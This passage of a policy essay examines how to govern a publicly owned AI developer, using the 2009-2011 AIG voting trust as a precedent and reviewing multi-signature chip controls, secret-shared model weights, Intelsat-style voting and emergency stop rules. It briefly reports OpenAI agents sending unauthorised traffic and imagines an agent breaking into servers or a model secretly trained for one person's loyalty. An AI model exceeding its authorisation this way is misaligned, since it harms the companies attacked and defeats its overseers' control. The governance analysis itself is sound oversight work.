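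This arrangement would be harder to copy for a developer that the US government owned outright. States generally cannot regulate federal bodies without Congress's permission, so Congress would have to let state attorneys general sue, and a later Congress could withdraw that right. The government could instead transfer its shares to a charity formed under state law, which would be subject to the state's ordinary powers over charities. In other countries, a regional government or a treaty partner could fill the state attorney general's role.

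The enforcer would also need notice of events other than mergers. A public developer could be required to report within a day any loss of control over a model, and to suspend the test until its safety committee explicitly approved a restart. The enforcer could then ask a judge to extend the suspension, using the developer's own records as evidence.

Most members of the body that appoints the company's directors should be people who do not sit on the company's board, and the body should have its own lawyers and technical staff. It would still need protection against a repeat of November 2023. California law makes it very hard to stop employees from joining a competitor, so a board there cannot just forbid a walkout. But the board can buy computing from several suppliers and refuse to give any investor a licence that would let it continue the work alone. If the state owned some of the computers,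 a supplier would have less power to threaten the board, but whoever controlled those computers would have another way to put pressure on the board.

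## The AIG trust that voted the US government's shares

From March 2009 to January 2011, three trustees cast nearly 80 percent of the votes in American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, for the benefit of the US Treasury. The AIG trust is a closer precedent for putting a government's shares under independent control than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation, because they use their votes for a private company's stated mission. But AIG's funders also had a great deal of power over the company, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

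### Why the votes went into a trust

In September 2008 AIG was about to run out of cash. One of its divisions had insured banks against losses on mortgage investments, and the banks demanded more collateral as those investments lost value. On 16 September the Federal Reserve authorised its regional bank in New York, the New York Fed, to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return the government would get 79.9 percent of the company. At 80 percent, the government would have had to add AIG's debts to its own balance sheet, according to the New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*. The stake fell to 77.9 percent in November, when the Treasury received a separate right to buy 2 percent.

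The Federal Reserve's governors had approved warrants, which are rights to buy shares later and carry no votes until used. Using them would have cost the government about $30 billion. Within a week, officials replaced them with preferred shares that cost $500,000 and carried votes from the day AIG issued them. Judge Wheeler found in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015), a later shareholder lawsuit, that the governors never voted on this change or on the trust. In an email, the New York Fed's outside lawyers called avoiding a shareholder vote that the government did not control "a primary goal".

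Lawyers at the New York Fed and the Treasury doubted that either could legally hold the voting shares, so Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, thought of putting them in a trust. The trust also dealt with a conflict of interest, since a lender might want AIG to sell its businesses quickly and repay the loan, while an owner might do better by waiting for higher prices.

The legal reason for the trust weakened in October 2008, when Congress passed a bank rescue law that, according to the New Bagehot Project, gave the Treasury a basis for holding the shares itself. The New York Fed still set up the trust in January 2009, but by then the conflict of interest was the better argument for it.

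### The trustees' duties and who could dismiss them

The New York Fed chose the first three trustees in consultation with the Treasury, and all of them had ties to the Federal Reserve. Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, and Jill Considine had sat on its board. Douglas Foshee, who ran a gas company, chaired the Houston branch of the Dallas Fed while he was a trustee. Peter Langerman, a fund manager, replaced Foshee in February 2010.

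The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) required the trustees to vote the shares for the Treasury's benefit and eventually sell them for as much as possible. The trustees could not join AIG's board, manage the company, or elect anyone to its board who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury in the previous year.

The trustees had to vote all the shares the same way, and if they could not agree, two of the three decided. If each trustee independently had the 20 percent chance of capture used earlier, an outsider would capture at least two of them 10.4 percent of the time. The real risk was probably higher because one institution had picked all three.

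If a trustee was unavailable and waiting could do serious harm, the remaining trustees could act without them, even if only one remained. If two remained and disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of AIG's independent directors. This rule avoided deadlock, but it could have let the directors settle a dispute about their own re-election.

Any two trustees could remove the third if they believed in good faith that this was best for the trust. The New York Fed could remove a trustee who faced charges for a serious crime of dishonesty, or whom it reasonably judged untrustworthy or neglectful. It also appointed every replacement. The trustees therefore had more protection than officials whom a president can dismiss at will, but the New York Fed, which was AIG's lender, decided whether there was cause to remove them.

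The agreement also set out two of the New York Fed's views for the trustees to consider. The Fed thought that repaying the government's loans and avoiding disruption to financial markets were both consistent with making the shares as valuable as possible. In October 2008 the future trustees wrote to Baxter that these aims might conflict, and the final agreement called the views non-binding. However, the trustees had to support four sets of changes to AIG's charter and the terms of its shares, including one to let AIG issue up to 19 billion ordinary shares instead of 5 billion.

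A trustee was not liable for a decision made in good faith, with no reason to think it unlawful, and in the reasonable belief that it followed the agreement and was not against the Treasury's interests. A separate clause covered the trustees' losses and legal costs. Its only condition about their conduct was that they had no reason to think it unlawful. If the trust could not pay at once, the New York Fed would pay and AIG would reimburse the Fed.

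J.W. Verret, a law professor, told Congress that the agreement's protections for the trustees were the most generous he had ever seen for people managing others' wealth, and that they could cover bad faith. Foshee called them appropriate. The trustees needed some protection, since each earned $100,000 a year for voting shares in a company whose other owners were already suing. But honest trustees would have lost little if the agreement had excluded bad faith from those protections.

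### New directors and a reverse stock split

By May 2009, two months after receiving the shares, the trustees had chosen five new candidates for AIG's board. After the annual meeting in 2010, their nominees held 11 of the board's 13 seats. After AIG's bonuses caused public anger, the trustees also pressed the chief executive, Edward Liddy, for a new pay policy that would reward long-term results.

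The trustees had no analysts of their own, only a law firm and someone to deal with the press, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *AIG* (2009), the transcript of a hearing that May. Foshee argued that the trustees could use the work of the many advisers AIG and the New York Fed already had. That saved money, but it left the trustees dependent for information on AIG, which they oversaw, and on the New York Fed, its lender.

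For a while, AIG's private shareholders had a veto over the trust's conversion of its preferred shares into ordinary ones. The trust could not convert until AIG had enough ordinary shares available to issue, and AIG's limit was 5 billion. Some shareholders sued in November 2008, and AIG conceded that raising the limit would need a separate vote of the ordinary shareholders. In June 2009 shareholders approved a reverse split, which turned every 20 ordinary shares into one so that AIG could stay on the New York Stock Exchange. The number of issued shares fell from about 3 billion to 150 million, but the limit stayed at 5 billion. This left ample room for the conversion, so the government never needed the separate vote.

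Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, argued that the government had planned the split to get around the veto. Wheeler found too little evidence of this, because every witness said shareholders had approved the split to keep AIG's stock exchange listing. The split still made the veto ineffective, because the veto covered only one of two ways to make shares available.

### What stayed with the lender

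The most important decisions came before the trustees had any shares. In September 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's staff found Liddy within three hours, and Paulson immediately offered him the chief executive job. Sarah Dahlgren, who led the New York Fed's team at AIG, told senior executives the next day that they were going to cooperate. Her team eventually included hundreds of officials and outside advisers. In November the New York Fed took over AIG's negotiations with the banks AIG had insured and arranged for them to receive full value.

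The lenders kept much of this power after the trust began to vote.

| Decision | Who made it once the trust had its shares |
|---|---|
| Electing AIG's directors | The trustees, after consulting the New York Fed |
| Restructuring AIG | AIG, with the agreement of the New York Fed and the Treasury |
| Providing more public money | The Federal Reserve and the Treasury |
| Selling the trust's shares | The trustees, but only with the New York Fed's approval |
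| Defending lawsuits against the trustees | The New York Fed |

The trustees commented on AIG's restructuring plan, but Feldberg told the House committee that the plan would go ahead only if the Federal Reserve and the Treasury accepted it. Liddy testified that the trustees did not attend AIG's board meetings, while Federal Reserve representatives attended nearly all of them.

When Representative Dennis Kucinich asked for the minutes of the trustees' meetings, Feldberg replied that he thought they belonged to the New York Fed, then said he might have put that too strongly. The agreement required the trustees to send their minutes to the New York Fed. But the minutes left out some of the most important discussions, because the trustees kept no record of their working sessions with AIG, the Treasury and the New York Fed on the restructuring. At the end of the hearing, the chairman, Edolphus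 Towns, said it was still not clear to the committee what the trustees did.

The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to monitor the bank rescues, reviewed the AIG case in 2010. One member, J. Mark McWatters, suggested that the trust might delay the sale of the shares and make bailouts seem more acceptable to taxpayers. His point about appearances is fair, because the trust let officials say that the government did not control AIG even though the government, as AIG's lender, had to approve the company's main plans.

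### Two courts disagree about control

Starr, whose controlling shareholder Maurice Greenberg had run AIG until 2005, sued the New York Fed and the US government. In 2012 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the case against the New York Fed, partly because he found that it did not control AIG. He relied on the text of the trust agreement, which gave the trustees absolute discretion over their votes. An appeals court upheld the dismissal.

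Wheeler reached the opposite conclusion in 2015, after a 37-day trial of the case against the government. He held that the New York Fed had no legal power to take the shares or run AIG, and that the trust was not independent, in part because the trustees had ties to the Federal Reserve and consulted it before votes. The Fed had also helped install AIG's chief executive and had a large team at the company. He awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan.

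The New York Fed's *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015) argued that the trustees had been independent and had acted independently. The Federal Circuit did not settle the question. Its decision in *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017) held that AIG shareholders such as Starr had no standing to sue over the government's acquisition of the shares, because the claim belonged to AIG. The decision set aside Wheeler's ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

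Wheeler's evidence is convincing about who ran AIG in its first months under government control, but weaker on whether the New York Fed dictated the trustees' votes, because Liddy's appointment and the monitoring team's arrival both came before the trust existed. The trustees seem to have had a real choice of directors, within limits the lender set. There is no obvious public example of the trustees voting against the New York Fed's wishes, but they may never have had a strong reason to, since they and the New York Fed both wanted AIG to survive and repay its loans.

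### What the public received

AIG repaid the last of the New York Fed's original loan on 14 January 2011. The trustees converted their preferred shares into about 563 million ordinary shares and transferred them to the Treasury, and the trust ended. The Treasury then held 92.1 percent of AIG, including shares it had received for other aid. By December 2012 it had sold them all for $51.6 billion, of which about $17.6 billion came from the trust's shares. Across all its assistance to AIG, the government got back about $22.7 billion more than it had put in.

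The trustees can take only part of the credit, because the New York Fed had set the price of the shares before the trust existed and financial markets recovered. The trustees had to write a plan for selling the shares, but the New Bagehot Project found no sign that anyone carried it out. They did give AIG a new board, though Nicola Sharpe, a law professor, has argued that better directors do not fix a board's poor monitoring of managers.

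### Trustees for a stake in an AI developer

The AIG case supports using trustees for a limited financial job. The share price could roughly measure the trustees' success, and their work would end when the government sold its shares. They also had little reason to quarrel, and Feldberg testified that they had been able to talk through every decision up to then.

Trustees of an AI developer would disagree about more than money. Two might want directors who would release a powerful model now to keep up with foreign rivals, while the third might want directors who would wait for better tests, and a rise in the share price would not show who was right. A law could limit the trustees' discretion by ranking their duties, for example by putting the prevention of catastrophic misuse ahead of financial return. AIG's trustees had no such ranking when they asked what to do if repayment and market stability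 conflicted.

A longer-lasting trust would also give more control to whoever appoints the trustees. The AIG trust held its shares for less than two years, and the New York Fed replaced only one trustee. Over 20 years, an official with the same power to appoint trustees could fill every seat several times, unless the trustees chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

A government can also put pressure on an AI developer without voting shares or lending money. It can buy the company's models for its armed forces, supply computing power or refuse export licences. If a minister gave the state's shares to trustees but kept those powers, the company's managers might still listen to the minister first. A rule requiring officials to copy their requests to the trustees should therefore also cover conditions in contracts and licences.

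The trustees would need their own technical staff and an observer at board meetings. Their minutes should go to a legislative committee that includes the opposition, as well as to the body that appointed them. The Sanders bill is somewhat better than the AIG agreement on disclosure, since its commission would have to publish how it voted its shares.

Congress would also need to clearly authorise the trust before it received any shares. Starr's lawsuit over the AIG shares lasted more than six years, and the government had sold all the shares long before the case ended. In that time, an AI developer could train several generations of models without its managers knowing whether the trustees' votes were valid.

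Trustees who back a costly delay in good faith should not have to fear bankruptcy, so the state should pay their legal costs but let them choose their own lawyers. The New York Fed controlled the defence of lawsuits against AIG's trustees, and had to provide separate lawyers only when it was also a party to the case and its interests conflicted with theirs. A government with that power over an AI trust could settle a case on terms that a trustee opposed, as long as the trustee admitted no wrongdoing and owed nothing personally.

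## Proposals to require several signatures before a model is trained or used

Trustees of an AI developer could replace its directors, as the AIG trustees could at AIG, but people can still train or use a model without the board's approval. A few engineers with the right passwords can start a training job, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can use the finished model. A board's vote against a training run works only if those engineers obey it. Most would, but an insider secretly training a model to be loyal to one person, as in Forethought's scenarios, would not. Some researchers therefore want to build the consent rule into the computers, so that the chips won't run a large job until enough keyholders have approved it.

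### Chips that wait for signatures

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggested dividing the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold digital votes and vetoes. Later proposals build on this paper.

The suggestion relies on digital signatures. Each keyholder has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key, which the chips store. In outline, an approval would work like this:

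1. The developer describes the job, including its code, data and maximum amount of computing, and calculates a short digital fingerprint of the description.
2. Each keyholder who approves the job signs the fingerprint with a private key.
3. The chips check the signatures against the public keys and start only if enough of them are valid.
4. If anyone changes the description, its fingerprint changes too, and the old signatures stop working.

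In the 2024 version, every party had to sign. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme dangers would justify it. They noted that it could stop one person from acting alone but would also let any party block useful research. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and developers guard those details closely. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

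In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would inspect everything going in and out. If someone forced the case open, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The processor could check that a large training run had a licence signed by all of a chosen set of governments, or by a majority of them. With seven governments, any one could block a run under the unanimity rule, and any four could block it under the majority rule.

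The licence would also expire. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so the owner could block an order to stop, but could not forge a renewal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. An owner who ignores the keyholders' decision to stop training could therefore continue until the current licence expires, which could take up to 30 days if licences last that long.

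### How much of this exists

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Ansari put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", and found no prototype. Designers still had to decide how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not respond. No public prototype on training chips seems to have appeared since.

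Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip checks for a valid signature on its basic software when it starts up. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a software experiment in which three keyholders controlled orders to halt AI agents. The program rejected all 1,000 orders in each test where too few keyholders had signed, and it also caught attempts to count one person's key twice. But counting signatures is much easier than making a chip that its owner, possibly a government with its own laboratories, cannot tamper with.

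Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even much simpler controls have met resistance. The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require a way to check where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Congress was still considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

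A state that owned a developer could put the signature check in the software that assigns jobs to a data centre's machines, without waiting for new chips. This would stop an ordinary engineer from starting a secret run, but the software's administrators could bypass it, so they would also need to watch one another.

### The comparison with nuclear locks

Sastry and colleagues compare their proposal to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which they say require several authorised people to open. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept weapons on its allies' territory in Europe. Soldiers who seized a weapon could not arm it without a code that their superiors controlled.

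The comparison works well for theft and unauthorised use. A lock inside the weapon protects it even when the guards fail, and the sealed case around a chip would do the same for the chip.

The nuclear system works less well as a precedent for sharing power, because a US president can order a strike without anyone's consent. The locks, and the separate rule that two people must act together, only keep others from using a weapon without such an order. An AI project that copied this system exactly would guard against disloyal staff but not against misuse by its director.

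Nuclear weapons and commercial AI models also differ in how often people use them. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life, but keyholders would have to leave a commercial model unlocked most of the time because it answers questions all day.

### Splitting a key among three people

Signatures can control what a chip does, but someone could still copy the file that contains a finished model. To guard against this, a developer can encrypt the model's weights and divide the decryption key among several people. The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

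Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the system picks a random slope, here 3, and gives each keyholder one point on the line y = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Keyholder | x | 7 + 3x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | (1, 10) |
| Ben | 2 | 13, which leaves 2 | (2, 2) |
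| Carla | 3 | 16, which leaves 5 | (3, 5) |

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and two points are enough to find it. From Ana's point to Ben's, y changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from Ana's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. Ben and Carla also find a slope of 3, and going back two steps from Ben's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. Ana and Carla are two steps apart, and y changes by −5 between them, which equals 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3 per step, so they also get 7.

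Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. The line through her point could have a secret of 0 and a slope of 10, or a secret of 4 and a slope of 6. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 matches exactly one slope, and since the slope was random, all 11 secrets remain equally likely.

Real keys are far longer, and higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. For a threshold of five, the curve has four random coefficients, so four keyholders who combine their shares still learn nothing about the secret.

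If Ben lies and gives his share as (2, 3), he and Ana will calculate the secret as 6, which won't unlock the file, though they could detect the error by checking against Carla's share. If any two of the three lose their shares, nobody can unlock the file again.

A larger problem is that once two people have reassembled the key, anyone who sees it can copy it and never need the others again. A sealed processor could combine the shares without revealing the key, and other methods let keyholders unlock a file without ever assembling the key in one place. With either method, the unlocked weights still have to stay on protected machines.

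### Weighted votes in a multinational project

The required signatures could come from countries. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, but do not address whether banning everyone else is politically feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a smaller, US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. The partnership would do its largest training runs at one site. The argument is that having several decision-makers would make misuse less likely, although the project would be less secure than a purely national one.

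The most detailed voting rules come from proposals modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's founders divided power in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the vote. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but could not block it permanently unless one of those three countries joined them.

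Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement for AI. It proposes nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

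| Decision | What it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, important decisions | The US and 12.5 points from others | The US, or the Europeans together |
| Intelsat, some of these after 60 days | The US and 8.5 points from others | The US, or the Europeans with Canada, Australia or Japan |
| AI project, ordinary decisions | More than half the votes | The US |
| AI project, major decisions | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | The US, or any four founders |
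| AI project, unlocking the weights | Six of nine founders | Any four founders |

The proposal is described as a work in progress, and some of its rules are inconsistent. Six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could not win a vote to release them. The draft treaty at the end also omits the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, which could remove the main check on the United States. Companies could buy some of the project's shares but would get no votes. If companies held 22 percent of the shares and these were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 percentage points, exactly the two thirds needed to make major decisions alone.

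Half the project's computing would be on US territory, so the other founders would also have access to kill switches in case the United States seized the data centres. A switch inside a building held by US soldiers would do little to deter a seizure. An expiring licence would be harder to defeat, since the chips would stop working unless the other founders kept renewing it.

Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement, and from 1973 the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes. Forethought's AI proposal also provides for new terms, within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That promise is weaker than Intelsat's was, because if one country gained a decisive advantage from AGI in those five years, its partners would have little to bargain with.

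A competing proposal, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and encourage people around the world to buy shares in them. It may be more practical, but scattered shareholders would have trouble stopping a company from training or using a model.

### What signatures cannot do

Someone who can bribe, threaten or dismiss a director can do the same to a keyholder. Encryption prevents chips that require five signatures from running with four, but it cannot show whether a signature was forced.

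A signature requirement also works only on machines that check for signatures. Once someone has copied unlocked weights to ordinary chips, the keyholders can no longer control how they are used. Petrie and colleagues propose that the chips encrypt every large model so that only other approved chips could run it. That would help with new models but not with copies that had already leaked, and developers would still have large stocks of older chips without this feature.

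Emergencies may also end before officials can vote. If an AI agent is breaking into another company's servers, five officials in different time zones cannot meet, read a technical report and sign an order before the agent finishes.

### Many signatures to start, one to stop

Several industries let one person stop work in an emergency. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites rocket launches, which a single "no-go" delays, and Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production without fear of punishment.

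The case for letting a single vote stop an AI training run is strong when a pause does little harm. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a paused run can usually resume close to where it stopped. If each of seven voters independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the rate used earlier, a necessary stop fails 14.8 percent of the time when it needs five votes and about once in 78,000 times when it needs one.

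That second figure is far too optimistic, because the keyholders would all depend on the same information. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. Seven keyholders who could stop the agents would therefore have had no reason to do so in May.

False alarms are the main drawback. If each of the seven has a 2 percent chance of stopping the run needlessly in any month, there is an 82 percent chance of at least one needless stop in a year. The average is about 1.7 a year, so if each lasted three days, the developer would lose about five days a year. That delay seems acceptable for a project that could be dangerous, but it would be far longer if each stop lasted until all seven agreed to resume.

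A keyholder could also use its power to stop the system against the other keyholders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a government that has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to renew everyone else's licences and pull ahead while its rivals' machines were idle. The paper's basic design therefore requires every government to approve new rules but lets a majority extend the existing ones. With seven governments, it would take four to shut the system down, though with only three, two could still threaten the third.

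They also consider the opposite view, that any major government should be able to halt AI development because everyone would bear the consequences. They think this would be more workable if the veto covered only the chips used for research, and chips running approved models for the public kept working under fixed basic rules. This division is sensible because stopping a model that hospitals rely on could hurt people the same day, while stopping a training run delays a product.

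A public developer could combine these ideas. Five of seven keyholders would have to sign before a large run started. The chips would then need renewed approval from all seven every hour. Each keyholder's computer would send this approval automatically unless the keyholder withdrew consent, so any one of them could stop the run within an hour. After three days, five keyholders could restart it over the objection of the others. A keyholder whose objection had failed would need a second person's support to stop the same run again. The developer would need backup computers for each keyholder, or a power cut could halt training.

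The keyholders would also have to practise. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A developer could hold unannounced drills in which one keyholder withdraws consent during a real training run and outside observers time how long the chips take to stop.
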